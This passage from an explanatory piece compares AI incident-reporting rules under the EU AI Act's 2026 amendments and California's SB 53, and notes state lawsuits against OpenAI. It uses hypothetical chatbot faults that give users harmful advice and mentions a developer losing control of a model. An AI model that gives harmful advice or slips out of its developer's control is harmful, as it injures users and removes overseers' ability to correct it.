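- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

One case is enough to meet the definition, which sets no minimum rate. The relapse fault would probably qualify if it occurred in a high-risk system. The nausea fault probably would not, even if it harmed a million people, because a day of nausea is hardly serious harm to anyone's health.

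"High-risk" is a legal category for particular uses, such as hiring, and a general chatbot may fall outside it. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments in 2026 postponed the obligations to December 2, 2027, for systems in listed uses and to August 2, 2028, for those covered by existing product-safety laws. Companies that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model will generally report to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority. The Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and the amendments did not postpone that duty to 2027.

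Starting on December 2, 2026, the same amendments ban AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems designed to make such images and systems that can foreseeably and reproducibly make them because they lack reasonable safeguards. In a future case like Grok's, a regulator would need to show that people could reliably produce the images, but wouldn't have to settle whether there were 1.8 million or 3 million.

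California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets a much higher bar for most harms. It requires developers of the most capable models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. One type of critical incident is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident that involves particular conduct, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. But if a developer loses control of a model and even one person is injured as a result, the developer must report it.

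Neither invented fault would meet SB 53's definitions. Even if the relapse fault had harmed 2,000 people, it would have done so through ordinary bad advice in separate conversations. The law therefore leaves out most harms that build up one user at a time.

Lawsuits can address those harms without any reporting threshold. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe suits that eight state attorneys general filed against the company on October 14, 2026. The attorneys general mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about products that were harmful, and they emphasize what it told parents. In such a case, a low average rate might be a weak defense if the company knew the rate was far higher among children or people in crisis.
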